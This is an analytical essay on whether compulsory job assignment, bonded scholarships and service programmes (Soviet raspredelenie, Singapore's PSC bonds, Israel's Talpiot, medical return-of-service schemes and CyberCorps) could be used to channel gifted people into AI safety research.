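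Many of the strongest pupils hoped to study at Mekh-mat, the mathematics faculty of Moscow State University. At the end of a university course came *raspredelenie* ("distribution"), the compulsory assignment of a first job. Grossman (1977), in *The National Politics of Labor Policy*, a paper by a CIA analyst, sets out how it worked under a decree of 1968:

1. Planners in Moscow approved a plan for the whole country, and each university had its own list of the enterprises that were to receive its graduates.
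2. A commission at the university matched students to these jobs at least four months before graduation. The head of the university chaired it, with a ministry official as deputy, and the Communist Party and its youth league sent representatives.
3. The graduate worked in the job for three years. During that time no other manager could hire her unless she had official papers.
4. If she stayed on for a full-time higher degree, the three years began when she finished it.

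According to Gateway to Russia's *How Soviet people got a job*, failing to turn up for an assigned job was for a long time a criminal offence, and in the early 1960s graduates did not receive their diplomas until they had worked for several years as assigned. In Leningrad in 1959, 130 of more than 7,000 graduates refused their postings, but the commission's decision still bound them.

The 1968 decree let commissions excuse disabled graduates, pregnant women and the spouses of military officers or of other graduates on assignment, if the plan had no suitable job for them. Evening and correspondence students were not liable to assignment at all, and by 1975 they made up more than a third of graduates from universities and technical colleges. About 15 per cent of those who were liable that year had permission to find their own work, so only a little over half of all graduates had to take an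 assigned job.

The commissions also made bad matches. An enterprise needed permission from above to dismiss an assigned graduate or even move him to another job in the same plant, so he might spend three years in a post that didn't suit him. In 1972 the government introduced a probationary year, apparently to limit such mistakes. A commission for AI safety would have a harder job, because it would have to guess which 25-year-olds were likely to have new ideas about alignment, while the Soviet commissions mostly had to match qualifications with vacancies.

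By then, the Soviet state directed labour mainly by means other than compulsion. Grossman writes that workers were generally free to choose their employers, and that planners set higher wages in the industries they wanted to expand.

### What the schools achieved without assignment

Karp credits the specialised schools with "hundreds if not thousands" of accomplished mathematicians, physicists and engineers. He doesn't say how many pupils they taught, so we can't work out what share went into research. The schools also picked children who were already good at mathematics, some of whom would have succeeded anywhere.

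Still, assignment explains very little of this success, because the government assigned engineers and agronomists in the same way. Soviet strength also varied widely within mathematics. According to Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Soviet mathematicians in the late 1980s published about a third as many papers as Americans overall, but 1.4 times as many in integral equations and only 0.06 times as many in statistics. Graduates in both fields had to take an assigned first job, so something else must have caused the difference.

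Borjas and Doran attribute most of the Soviet Union's strength in particular fields of mathematics to where great teachers happened to be. Kolmogorov attracted brilliant students to Moscow State University for four decades, and the subjects that he and his pupil Vladimir Arnold developed were still Soviet strengths in the 1980s. State funding mattered less, though a shortage of money for equipment held back computer science. Politics may have held back statistics, since a mathematician Borjas and Doran consulted said it was dangerous to specialise in a subject that involved massaging sensitive data.

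The historian Slava Gerovitch argues in *Parallel Worlds* (2013) that Soviet mathematics thrived because mathematicians built their own institutions around the official ones. His *The Kitchen and the Dacha* (2024) gives examples. Israel Gelfand, whose work on defence projects gave him influence, found Jewish mathematicians jobs in out-of-the-way laboratories when the regular academic institutions would not employ them. One of them, Joseph Bernstein, supervised a student at home without pay while a university professor was the official supervisor. Vladimir Drinfeld, who later won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, learned a theory he needed from Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro, who had lost his university post after signing a protest letter.

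Bernstein's student Andrei Zelevinsky recalled that hardly anyone at his institute went to the office, because there was nowhere to sit. When an inspection was due, the management phoned everyone and they came in. Evidently the state could put a mathematician on an institute's payroll without much control over what he thought about. An enhanced person assigned to a safety institute could likewise do the minimum there and spend her evenings on capabilities research.

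The schools may have succeeded partly because of compulsion. Sonin (2012), in *Why Russians Excel in Math and Physics*, argues that the most talented and ambitious people chose mathematics and physics mainly because other careers were closed to them. They had difficulty entering business or politics, and the authorities kept them out of many cultural fields. Gerovitch, in *Informal Social Institutions in Soviet Mathematics*, mentions another explanation, common among historians, that mathematics attracted talent because the Party interfered with it less than with biology or philosophy. Both explanations may be true. If Sonin is right, though, a country that copied the schools but left every other career open would get fewer mathematicians from them.

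Such a school can attract interested pupils without assigning them jobs afterwards. After the Soviet system ended, Karp gave questionnaires to 37 pupils at a mathematics school in St Petersburg. When asked what made them work hard at mathematics, 22 said they were interested in it or liked it, and seven said they would need it later. This small pilot study could not show what the pupils went on to do. Britain considered basing its first specialist maths free schools on Kolmogorov's, according to TES's *From Russia, with Gove*.

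The Soviet government found it easier to open mathematics schools than to maintain their quality. In the 1970s officials suspected the pupils of dissent and suppressed free discussion. Kolmogorov's boarding school became more like a cramming school for university entrance, and paid more attention to applicants' social background and less to their talent. In the late 1980s the Party leadership called for more mathematics schools, and their number grew quickly. Most had the name and the extra lessons but not the research, partly because too few teachers could lead it. A government opening dozens of schools for future alignment researchers would probably run out of suitable teachers even sooner than the Soviet Union did.

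### The applicants Mekh-mat turned away

From the early 1970s until 1989 or 1990, Mekh-mat's examiners kept out applicants whom the authorities considered undesirable. Most were Jews, but they also included the few applicants who had not joined the Party's youth league. *Entrance Examinations to the Mekh-mat*, a first-hand account by Shen, a mathematician who entered the faculty in 1974, describes the examiners' methods. They gave these applicants much harder problems than the others. In 1986, two examiners set a problem that 91 of 100 contestants had failed to solve at a national olympiad the year before. Examiners questioned one applicant for five and a half hours, and gave another no credit because he had written "x = 1;2" where they wanted "x = 1 or x = 2".

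In 1979 two campaigners, Kanevskii and Senderov, collected the results of applicants from several of Moscow's mathematical schools. The table gives their figures for Mekh-mat and two leading physics institutes, MIFI and MFTI.

| Admitted to | Applicants with no Jewish parent or grandparent | Applicants with a Jewish parent or grandparent |
|---|---|---|
| Mekh-mat | 40 of 47 (85%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
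| MIFI | 26 of 54 (48%) | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| MFTI | 39 of 53 (74%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |

Ability can't explain the gap, because 26 of the 40 Mekh-mat applicants with Jewish family had won olympiad prizes, compared with 14 of the 47 others. The campaigners were not neutral, since they wanted to expose discrimination, but they would have had to get a great many results wrong to produce a difference this large by mistake. Officials did not always know who was Jewish. Saul, an American teacher, writes that they often went by surname, and so also discriminated against ethnic Russians with foreign-sounding names.

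Many of the young people at risk of rejection applied elsewhere, for example to an oil and gas institute that taught applied mathematics. From 1979 volunteers gave some of them free university-level lectures on Saturdays, until the authorities arrested Kanevskii, Senderov and one of the participants. Shen remembers that some of those who did not get into Mekh-mat were very gifted, but very few became professional mathematicians. The unofficial network helped to produce Fields medallists, as Gerovitch says, but for most of these students it did not make up for losing a place at the university.

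The Soviet government had good reason to want strong mathematicians, but its leading mathematics faculty rejected many of the strongest candidates. According to Shen, taking part in the entrance examinations had become a way for staff to prove their loyalty. Officials who assigned enhanced people to safety research would also have superiors to please, and might reject the best candidates because of their nationality or politics.

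### What happened when the compulsion ended

Compulsory job placement ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, and mathematicians could then emigrate or go into business. If only compulsion had kept them in mathematics, large numbers would probably have left the field.

Borjas and Doran have the most relevant figures. They combined databases of mathematical papers, citations and doctorates, and identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians who published at least one paper between 1970 and 1989. They counted a mathematician as an émigré if most affiliations on their papers after 1992 were outside the former Soviet Union. Only 1,051 (9 per cent) met this test, and 336 of them went to the United States.

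| Group | People | Mean papers, 1978–91 | Mean papers, 1992–2008 | Median papers, 1978–91 | Median papers, 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet émigrés to the US | 336 | 17.8 | 27.2 | 13 | 21 |
| Soviet émigrés elsewhere | 715 | 14.6 | 28.8 | 10 | 22 |
| All other Soviet mathematicians | 11,173 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 5 | 1 |
| American mathematicians | 29,392 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 3 | 1 |

In the third row, the Soviet median fell from five papers to one, which may reflect age rather than a great many people giving up research. Everyone in the sample was already publishing before 1990, so many would have retired or slowed down by 2008. The American median also fell, from three to one, although nobody had forced the Americans into mathematics. The mean for the Soviet mathematicians who did not emigrate hardly changed, so some of them must have stayed very productive.

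We can't tell from these figures whether Soviet direction lasted. A person counted as an émigré only if they published after 1992, so a mathematician who moved to New York, joined a bank and never wrote another paper would appear in the third row, along with those who stayed in Moscow. Also, about half of the Soviet mathematicians had started publishing by 1980, so most of that half would have finished any three-year assignment well before 1991. The end of the Soviet Union opened borders and other professions to them, and many evidently still preferred mathematics.

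The most successful mathematicians were the most likely to emigrate. The émigrés were 9 per cent of the group, but a calculation from the averages shows that they wrote about 15 per cent of its papers before 1992, and that those papers earned around 30 per cent of its citations. Some of those citations came later, when living in the West may have made the émigrés better known. Other countries then benefited from their training. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, told *The New York Times* in 1990 that a problem had stumped him for 20 years, and that he had asked everyone in America who might help before a Soviet visitor finally could. Enhanced people of exceptional ability would presumably find it just as easy to leave a country that had trained them for safety research.

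Borjas and Doran mainly studied how the newcomers affected American mathematicians. Soviet mathematics had developed in isolation, so some Americans suddenly had many rivals in their specialities while others had hardly any. They scored Americans by how closely their earlier work resembled Soviet work, then compared their output before and after 1992. An American whose choice of fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly lost about 0.13 papers a year relative to one whose choice was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, a third of the average American's output. The émigrés' papers roughly offset American mathematicians' total loss, so overall output did not grow much.

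The likely reason is that university posts and the attention of other mathematicians were both limited. Safety research could have the same trouble if many enhanced people arrived at once and the number of jobs stayed the same, although a government that directed them into the field could also pay for more posts.

The effects of the Soviet policy may have lasted longest in ordinary schools. Sonin wrote in a 2012 newspaper column that young Russians were still good at mathematics and physics but knew little economics, because many of their teachers had chosen those subjects when other professions were closed. He gave no data, but teachers plausibly keep passing on their subject after the policy that led them to it has ended.

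### Who chooses the field

A state that copied the Soviet olympiads, mathematics schools and secure research posts could probably draw many talented people into mathematics or computer science, whether or not they were enhanced. Getting them to choose AI safety over capabilities research is harder. The Soviet record suggests that individual teachers such as Kolmogorov had more influence than the planners on which specialty mathematicians chose within their field.

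A government could still use job assignment to staff a safety institute, leaving aside whether it has the right to compel anyone. But it could staff a capabilities laboratory the same way, by putting a different employer on the commission's list. Karp writes that the Soviet leadership valued physicists and mathematicians partly because they were building the country's nuclear shield. A government that expected similar military advantages from AI would have a strong reason to assign its most gifted graduates to capabilities research.

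Belarus brought back compulsory placement in 1997, mainly to fill unpopular jobs such as medicine and teaching in areas contaminated by the Chernobyl accident. Times Higher Education reported in 1999 that graduates of state universities who left within two years would have to repay the cost of their education. A deputy education minister later defended the system to Equal Times, saying that students could avoid it by paying for their own studies. Compulsion makes some sense for jobs like these, because even a reluctant doctor helps a village that has none. It makes much less sense for alignment if Benson-Tilsen is right that the field is short of difficult new ideas, because graduates can't produce those on command.

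## Scholarships tied to state service in Singapore and Israel

Singapore and Israel use gentler means than Soviet job assignment to bring gifted people into state work. Each government chooses them at about 18 and pays for their university education in return for several years of work. For about a year in the 1980s, Singapore's government also tried to increase the number of gifted children, but it never set out to direct those same children into state work.

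### The Graduate Mothers' Scheme

In *Talent for the Future* (1983), his prepared speech for the National Day Rally, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew credited Singapore's growth to nearly 24 years of hard work and saving. He also feared that the country would run short of talented people. His argument went roughly like this:

1. People inherit most of their talent from their parents.
2. University graduates have more talent, on average, than other people.
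3. Women with degrees are less likely than other women to marry and have children, and some marry men with less education.
4. Each generation will therefore contain a smaller share of talented people than the last.

Robert Graham had opened his sperm bank three years earlier out of much the same fear. Lee's second step is doubtful for Singapore at that time, because many clever women must have grown up too poor to go to university.

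In 1984 Singapore's government gave graduate mothers tax rebates and housing priority, and gave their children priority in primary school registration, according to The New Paper's *Do you know these events* (2015). It also offered cash to poor women with little education if they agreed to be sterilised after their first or second child.

The scheme caused a fierce debate. Popular primary schools had limited places, so a child whose mother had no degree could lose a place to a graduate's child. At the general election that December, the ruling People's Action Party won 77 of the 79 seats. But its share of the vote fell by 12.83 percentage points to 64.83 per cent, its lowest since independence, according to *1984 Singaporean general election*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Voters had other grievances too, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the scheme. The government scrapped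 most of it in 1985.

Lee kept pursuing the aim. *Singapore Tries to Help Its Educated Women Trade Spinsterhood for Motherhood*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports a later speech in which he said that his policies were working and that he was finding husbands for women graduates. He did not want to wait for the controversy to pass, because "every year that passes by is a year lost". People who want enhanced researchers before AGI arrives have the same reason to hurry.

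Even if parents had responded well, the scheme would have added few exceptionally able children. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Singapore had 40,000 births a year, including 2,000 to graduate mothers, and that the graduates' children had an average IQ of 108, compared with 100 for other children. If the incentives raised graduate births by a fifth, 400 more children would be born each year. About 28 of them would have IQs above 130, compared with about 1,000 such children born each year without the scheme. The extra children would have reached 18 in 2002 at the earliest, and the scheme did not influence what they did then.

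Singapore's scholarships affect what people do at 18, and selection doesn't depend on who an applicant's mother is. In *Selection Criteria for Public Service Scholarships* (2025), Chan Chun Sing, the minister in charge of the public service, listed academic results, community service, school activities and psychometric tests among the criteria. A similar scholarship for AI safety could start now with gifted students who aren't genetically enhanced, and enhanced people could compete for it later.

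### What a Singapore scholar signs

Singapore's Public Service Commission (PSC) gives scholarships to students who will later work for the government. Most apply as they leave school, though some apply partway through a degree. In return, they accept a service obligation called a bond. It lasts six years for a first degree in an English-speaking country, five for one elsewhere abroad and four for one in Singapore, according to AskGov's *What is the study duration and bond period for the PSC scholarships?* A separate scholarship for master's students has a three-year bond.

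Most PSC scholars have the longest bond. From 2023 to 2025, a third of them studied in Britain and another third in the United States, according to Chan's *Breakdown of Scholarship Recipients by Country*. A woman who starts a four-year American degree at 19 would finish her bond at about 29. A man would usually finish at about 31, because he does two years of national service before university.

Scholars who stay in the public service also have a chance of joining the Administrative Service, the corps that supplies its senior leaders. Until 2003, they could be appointed straight from university. Officers now generally have to work elsewhere in the public service for at least a few years first, as Chan explained in an answer published in the Leader of the Opposition's *Breakdown of officers in administrative services by background* (2023). Scholars who resign early lose that chance, which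 may matter more to an ambitious 25-year-old than the penalty.

### How many break their bonds

Few government scholars in Singapore leave early. Chan told parliament in *Termination of scholarship bonds by Government scholarship recipients* (2025) that ministries and other government agencies awarded 4,500 scholarships between 2014 and 2023, or 450 a year. In an average year, 10 scholars broke their bonds while still studying and 14 resigned before they had served the full term. Dividing 24 by 450 suggests that about 5 per cent of scholars eventually break their bonds. The true share would be a little higher if the number of awards has grown, because the people leaving now would come from earlier, smaller groups.

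An earlier answer, *STEM scholarships statistics* (Teo, 2016), covers the kind of student a safety programme would want. It reports that 511 people won scholarships from three government bodies between 2007 and 2012 to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics abroad. By March 2016, 24 of them, again about 5 per cent, had left before completing their bonds. The other 487 were still studying or working for the agencies.

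Hardly any of the 487 had yet been free to leave, so the high retention doesn't show that scholars stay by choice. A student who won a scholarship in 2007, took a four-year degree and owed six years of work would have finished that work in 2017. Neither Chan nor Teo gave a figure for how many scholars stay once their bonds end. Without one, we can say that the bonds keep nearly everybody for most of a decade, but not that they produce lifelong public servants.

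### Whether paying is enough

A PSC scholar who leaves early has to repay the value of the scholarship, and Chan said the sum takes into account the years already served. Some other bonds in Singapore charge interest. For the state's tuition grants, the rate is 10 per cent a year, compounded annually, according to the Ministry of Education's *Liquidated damages*. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) charges the same rate on the scholarship bonds it administers. NTU's *Non-Fulfilment of Bond Obligations* adds that the scholar's guarantors are also liable.

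Suppose such a scholarship pays S$50,000 at the start of each year of a four-year degree. A graduate who never starts the bonded job would owe

50,000 × (1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ S$255,000

A penalty this large would frighten most 23-year-olds, and their sureties even more. But a job that paid S$43,000 a year more than the bonded one would cover it within six years, and an AI company that wanted a graduate badly enough could pay the whole sum when it hired her. A buy-out penalty is therefore least likely to keep people when a rich competitor wants them, which is when a safety programme would need it most.

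Singaporeans disagree about whether a scholar who pays to leave a bond has done anything wrong. In 1998 Philip Yeo, then chairman of the Economic Development Board, began publicly naming scholars who broke their bonds. When Chng Hee Kok, a member of parliament from the ruling party, objected, Yeo suggested that Chng resign. Official wording still varies. The Ministry of Education tells students what they must pay if they "decide to buy out" a bond, which presents leaving as an option. NTU calls people who leave "bond defaulters" and says that Singapore takes a very serious view of scholars' obligations.

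The case for treating the buy-out as an option is that the government wrote a price for leaving into the contract. It gets its money back, sometimes with more interest than a bank would pay. It also knows it is signing teenagers, some of whom will find at 24 that they are bad at the work or hate it. If it thinks the price is too low, it can raise it for the next group of scholars.

On the other side, the government wanted to recruit an official, and getting its money back does not give it one. The scholar also took a place that might have gone to another applicant who would have completed the service. Someone who only wanted money for university could have borrowed it, without the prestige of a scholarship or a promise to serve.

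I would put most weight on what the scholar intended when she signed. If she planned from the start to take the degree and leave, she deceived the government, and repaying the money doesn't change that. If she meant to serve and changed her mind five years later, she has let her employer down, but I find it hard to see why anyone should also publish her name if she pays what she owes under the contract.

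If Benson-Tilsen is right about the shortage of new ideas, repayment would compensate a safety programme less well than it compensates a ministry. A ministry can use the money to train another competent official, but a programme that lost the one scholar likely to have a new idea could not use S$255,000 to replace her.

A sponsor's research priorities can also change during a bond. In March 2026 the member of parliament Kenneth Tiong asked how many scholars of A\*STAR, Singapore's agency for scientific research, were still serving bonds when their fields lost priority in a new national research plan, and whether the agency would release those for whom it had no related work. Gan (2026) replied in *Written reply to PQ on A\*STAR scholarship recipients’ research fields*. A student who accepted a bond at 18 to study one approach to alignment could easily find at 27 that her sponsor had abandoned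 it, so a fair contract would then let her leave without a penalty.

### How Talpiot chooses and trains people

Israel's Talpiot programme resembles a scheme for alignment researchers more closely than Singapore's scholarships do, because its founders wanted new ideas. In 1974, after the 1973 war, the physicists Felix Dothan and Shaul Yatziv proposed that the army bring together creative people to invent weapons that no other army had (Matania 2022, *Behind Mandatory Service in Israel*). The air force's head of research and development later persuaded the chief of staff, and the programme began in 1979.

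Talpiot now recruits 50 people a year, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Nurturing Future Generations*. They train for three years and commit to six more in the army or the ministry. As in Singapore, they make this decision at about 18. They finish at about 27.

Matania writes that the Israeli army screens conscripts for Talpiot before it screens them for anything else, and that the programme takes the top 0.1 per cent in science and mathematics. *The U.S. Can Learn From Israel’s Cognitive Meritocracy*, an admiring account, describes how interviewers gave about 200 shortlisted candidates logical puzzles and asked them to explain physical phenomena well beyond what they had learned at school. Some members of the first classes were brilliant but hard to work with, so the selectors added personality tests and stressful simulations to judge teamwork, leadership and motivation.

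Recruits study physics, mathematics or computer science at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem while learning how the army works. They spend nearly all their time together, and the programme removes those who fall behind, according to Beliefnet's *The World's Fastest Learning Curve*. After training, each recruit gets a military research assignment tailored to them.

Matania thinks the programme changes what some recruits choose to study. He argues that most very able 18-year-olds have not yet settled on a profession, so the army can guide them towards the sciences it needs by explanation rather than compulsion. After ordinary service, he thinks, many would probably have become engineers or gone into something unrelated to technology. An AI safety programme would want to have the same effect. But Matania presents this effect as a presumption, and he is a Talpiot graduate who went on to found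 Israel's National Cyber Bureau.

### Why recruits accept nine years

Nine years is a long commitment for an 18-year-old, but most Jewish Israelis have to serve anyway, men for 32 months and women for 24, and those who want a degree take it afterwards. Matania estimates that the army's elite technology recruits spend eight to ten years on study and service combined, while their friends take about eight years on average to finish ordinary service and university. A Talpiot recruit therefore spends perhaps a year longer than those friends, and finishes with a degree and six years of research experience.

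He believes this arrangement is fragile. If the government cut ordinary service to a year or two, someone who chose it could get a degree and then work for five or six years at a high-tech salary before a Talpiot classmate finished serving. Better pay would not solve the problem. Israel's civilian security agencies offer better pay and conditions than the army, he writes, but they still lose recruits to high-tech companies and depend on conscripts for their core research.

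A country without conscription would start from a worse position than the one Matania fears. If Britain offered an AI safety scholarship with a six-year bond, the student's friends would have no service obligation, so she would feel all six years as a loss. The sponsor would have to compensate her with money, interesting work or a cause she cared about.

Matania also thinks that money can weaken a cause. Most of these recruits come from communities where people expect one another to serve. He warns that once the army measures service in money, people will think it legitimate to serve for less time or not at all. This is his opinion, and he gives no data for it, but it is relevant to Singapore's dispute over buy-outs. A buy-out gives people who signed up by mistake a fair way to leave, but it may also lead some people to see their promise as a debt.

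### Where Talpiot's graduates went

Nobody seems to have measured whether Talpiot makes Israel's weapons better. Brigadier General Benny Aminov, who heads military research and development at the Ministry of Defense, acknowledged in Globes' *Study: IDF Talpiot program excels in producing entrepreneurs* (2026) that the ministry had not studied the programme's effect on defence. He pointed to the Israel Defense Prize, which Talpiot graduates often share. According to the ministry's page, about 10 per cent of the 850 people who had graduated by 2013 had received prestigious security awards. The defence establishment gives these awards, so they show that it values the graduates, but not what it would have achieved without them.

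There are better figures on careers. Omer Doron, a Talpiot graduate, and Ilya Strebulaev, a professor at Stanford, studied the programme's alumni over its whole history. Globes reported these results:

| What graduates did | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Became entrepreneurs | About 25% |
| Founded a company worth more than $1 billion | About 3% |
| Became professors at leading universities | About 9% |
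| Reached the rank of colonel | More than 80 people |

Talpiot produced slightly more than 1,000 graduates in its first 40 years, so colonels probably make up about 7 per cent of them. If so, more than three times as many graduates became entrepreneurs as colonels. The two groups can overlap, since a colonel can retire and start a company. Three of the four founders of Wiz, a security company that Google bought for $32 billion, came from Talpiot.

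Globes compares the 3 per cent with Stanford's master's course in business, where 0.6 per cent of graduates founded such a company. The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Talpiot selects a tiny, extremely able fraction of Israel's 18-year-olds, many of whom would presumably have done well anyway. A fairer comparison would be with applicants who reached the final round and just missed a place.

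Popular accounts tend to credit Talpiot with everything its graduates do. In ISRAEL21c's *The IDF incubator for Israel’s future CEOs*, Aharon Beth-Halachmi says that almost every graduate has done something important and creative, but he is not a neutral judge, since he is the officer who helped persuade the army to set up the programme. Baram and Ben-Israel argue in *The academic reserve* that writers on Israel's start-ups have overlooked a much larger scheme, begun in the 1950s, in which the army sends selected school leavers to university before a longer period of service. If they are right, an early degree may account for some of what people credit to Talpiot's special training.

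The figures on entrepreneurs are discouraging for someone who wants to direct careers. The army wanted new weapons and got about six years of research from each graduate, but many then left to work elsewhere. An editorial in Azure complained that many recent graduates were living and working in Silicon Valley. This may not be much of a problem for Israel, because successful companies pay taxes and some of them sell to the army. It would be a serious problem for a safety programme if its graduates left at 27 to build more capable AI.

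### Two contracts compared

| | PSC scholarships | Talpiot |
|---|---|---|
| Age at commitment | About 18; some apply during a degree | About 18 |
| Work owed after training | Four to six years for a first degree | Six years |
| Cost of leaving early | Repayment, reduced for years served | A recruit who drops out of training still owes ordinary military service |
| Peers | Scattered over universities in several countries | About 50 people who live and study together |
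| Sense of mission | Public service, with a good career for those who stay | National defence, in a society that expects service |

Talpiot probably creates the stronger loyalty, since its members train together to counter a danger that their families also face. A safety programme could copy the small, close class more easily than the shared danger. Its students might believe that AI threatens everyone, but their neighbours would not be sending their children to work on it. In a close class, some departures could also lead to others. If the three most admired members of a group of 50 joined an AI company, the rest would have friends there to recommend them.

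Both governments had jobs waiting. Singapore's ministries need officials every year, and Matania reports that Israel's military research units want more Talpiot graduates than they can get. The number of posts that such a scheme needs is easy to work out:

posts ≈ scholars per year × years owed

Talpiot takes 50 recruits a year, each of whom owes six years of service, so they fill about 300 posts at any time. A safety programme of the same size would need 300 posts too, and enough experienced researchers to supervise 300 people in their twenties. If each post cost an assumed $200,000 a year, including equipment and supervision, the programme would cost $60 million a year, excluding the students' degrees. A sponsor that recruited students before arranging jobs for them would have to release them from their bonds or find them other work, and AI companies would probably be the first to make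 them an offer.

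## Scholarships with service obligations in medicine and American cybersecurity

Singapore's ministers have said how many scholars break their bonds, but not how many stay after their bonds end. Researchers have studied both questions in medicine, because many governments help pay for health workers' training in return for a few years' work in places that are short of them.

### What the health schemes achieved

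*Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) reviewed 43 studies of such schemes. Some schemes give a scholarship or loan to students who sign up before or early in their training. Others pay off the student debts of qualified doctors who sign up, or give them cash. Thirty-four of the studies covered the United States, where medical students pay high tuition fees, and only one covered a developing country.

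Twenty-five schemes had enough data to show how many people kept their promise. On average, 71 per cent of those who had finished training and were available to work had completed their service or were doing it, with individual schemes ranging from 33 to 100 per cent. The rest bought their way out or defaulted, but the review doesn't give separate figures for the two. By comparison, only about one in twenty of Singapore's government scholars breaks a bond.

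Some schemes let participants buy out of their service obligation for half of what they had received, without interest, while others charged up to three times the loan plus interest. Schemes with no buy-out kept 84 per cent of their participants, compared with 67 per cent for schemes that had one, but only four schemes had no buy-out, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence is clearer about when people should sign. American state schemes that committed students lost significantly more of their participants than schemes that committed people after training. Bärnighausen and Bloom think this is because preferences change. A student who likes the idea of family medicine may come to prefer a speciality that needs equipment rural clinics lack. Someone who promises at 18 to work on alignment has at least as much to learn about which work they prefer. A sponsor could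 instead pay off the debts of people who have already tried safety research, but many of them would have stayed in it without the money.

In six of seven studies, participants who had finished their service were less likely than other health workers to remain where they had started, but in 11 of 13 they were more likely to work in some area that was short of staff. That would suit a safety sponsor, who should not much mind which institute a researcher works for as long as she stays in the field.

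However, people choose whether to join these schemes, and those who do may already have planned to do the work. A doctor who always meant to return to the poor county where she grew up, for example, has good reason to accept money for doing so. A few studies tried to allow for this, for example by asking doctors what they had intended before they joined, but none could rule out that participants would have done the same work anyway. The review therefore concludes that nobody has shown that the schemes increased the supply of health workers. Studies of whole regions are also inconclusive. One credited a scheme in northern Ontario with bringing in more doctors by 1972, but another, which followed the region until 1986, found that it had not caught up with the rest of the province.

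Participants' satisfaction seems to depend partly on how sponsors treat them. In North Carolina, 71 per cent of the participants interviewed said they would enrol again, but only 20 per cent of 183 written accounts by members of the National Health Service Corps, the largest American scheme, were positive. Schemes with satisfied participants had generally taken care to match people to places and to support them once they arrived.

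Bärnighausen and Bloom left out schemes for medical researchers, reasoning that researchers have different motives, and military schemes, reasoning that an army has more control over its members. The 71 per cent figure therefore comes from people who treat patients, and may be a poor guide to alignment researchers or to a programme like Talpiot.

Later evidence is still uncertain. *General practice workforce retention strategies*, a review of earlier reviews, found mixed results across five studies of family doctors, though the three with comparison groups had positive results. In one, Canadian doctors with funded training were 3.2 times less likely to leave an area short of doctors during the repayment period. That result is partly just evidence that a contract keeps doctors in place while it lasts.

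Some sponsors don't know what became of their students. *Investing in health workers* set out to measure the cost of schemes in Eswatini, South Africa, Botswana and Lesotho, but its final analysis covered only 1,225 of 5,616 recipients, and only Eswatini had any data on repayments. *Identifying the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats (SWOT) of return-of-service bursary schemes* reports one strength and 17 weaknesses, including outdated documents and rigid policies, based on interviews with nine officials who ran schemes in three of these countries.

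### CyberCorps before 2025

The American government kept better records of CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, which it started in 2000 to recruit people who could protect its computers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research and education, gives the money to universities, which choose the students. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal hiring rules, approves the students' jobs and checks that they do them.

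CyberCorps gives a student tuition and a stipend for up to three years, and she then owes the government the same number of years' work. She has 18 months after graduation to start a qualifying job. If she doesn't serve, she must repay the scholarship or it becomes a student loan, with interest from the date of the award. CyberCorps had awarded $621 million to about 4,700 people, according to MeriTalk, by the time the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in 2022, an average of roughly $132,000 each.

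For two decades, CyberCorps worked well in exchanging scholarships for government service. According to the National Science Foundation's *2023 Biennial Report* (2024), the programme had 4,512 graduates by October 2023, and 94 per cent of them had found government posts. The National Security Agency hired 762. Among those who started work from 2012 onwards, 83 per cent had a job within six months of graduating. Congress had made hiring easier by letting federal agencies recruit CyberCorps graduates without open competition.

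The 94 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 71 per cent in medicine, because it counts people who got a job rather than people who finished their service. It is still a very good record for a programme that asks students to commit to a first job years in advance.

Less is known about what graduates did after their service. In a 2023 survey of people who had finished their service between one and eight years earlier, 31 per cent were still in the position they had entered after graduation. But GAO had already warned that OPM's survey results were unreliable because only 32 to 50 per cent of recipients responded. Some of those who left their first post may also have moved to another government agency, so the survey doesn't show how many went to private companies.

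It was very hard to get out of the agreement without paying. Between 2014 and 2023 the programme released 12 students from their obligations, one only partially. It allowed release only for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship. The strict rules seemed to matter little while almost everybody could find a job.

### When the government stopped hiring

In 2025 the Trump administration froze federal hiring and cut staff. From February, students received emails withdrawing job offers from NASA, the health department and other agencies, according to Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). The organisers cancelled the next annual career fair in Washington. Many officials who had mentored the students lost their jobs or left.

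The obligation stayed in force. In July OPM suggested that scholars "get creative" in their job search, and reminded them that working for a government contractor would not count toward the obligation. One student, who had given up a ten-year corporate career to serve the country, said of the money, "this isn't a loan." Another, at Indiana University, already had more than $100,000 of debt from a first degree and expected to owe another $150,000.

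About 250 scholars began organising to get help, and many sought legal advice. They shared job openings even though they were competing for them. In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, several said they regretted joining. One who considered a private job felt guilty because they had promised to work for the government, and worried that it might cause trouble for the university.

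That November OPM planned a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). OPM also told MeriTalk that it had not yet moved any scholars into repayment, so the students had faced the threat of a large debt but had not yet been required to repay it.

In April 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defence, cancelled about 100 summer internships it had promised. It did so because Congress had not agreed on funding for its parent department, according to Government Executive's *CyberCorps summer internships canceled by cybersecurity agency amid DHS funding lapse* (2026). An official apologised to students for giving them the run-around "two years in a row".

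In the spring of 2026, OPM and NSF also changed the programme's purpose. They emailed universities to say that students enrolling now would be unemployable in two or three years without a substantial background in AI, and required a plan for teaching them about it. Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026) reported that the same email suspended the target of placing 70 per cent of graduates in federal jobs. Around 300 existing scholars learned that they belonged to the "legacy" programme. One told CyberScoop that almost all of the scholars' universities had been discouraging students from using AI.

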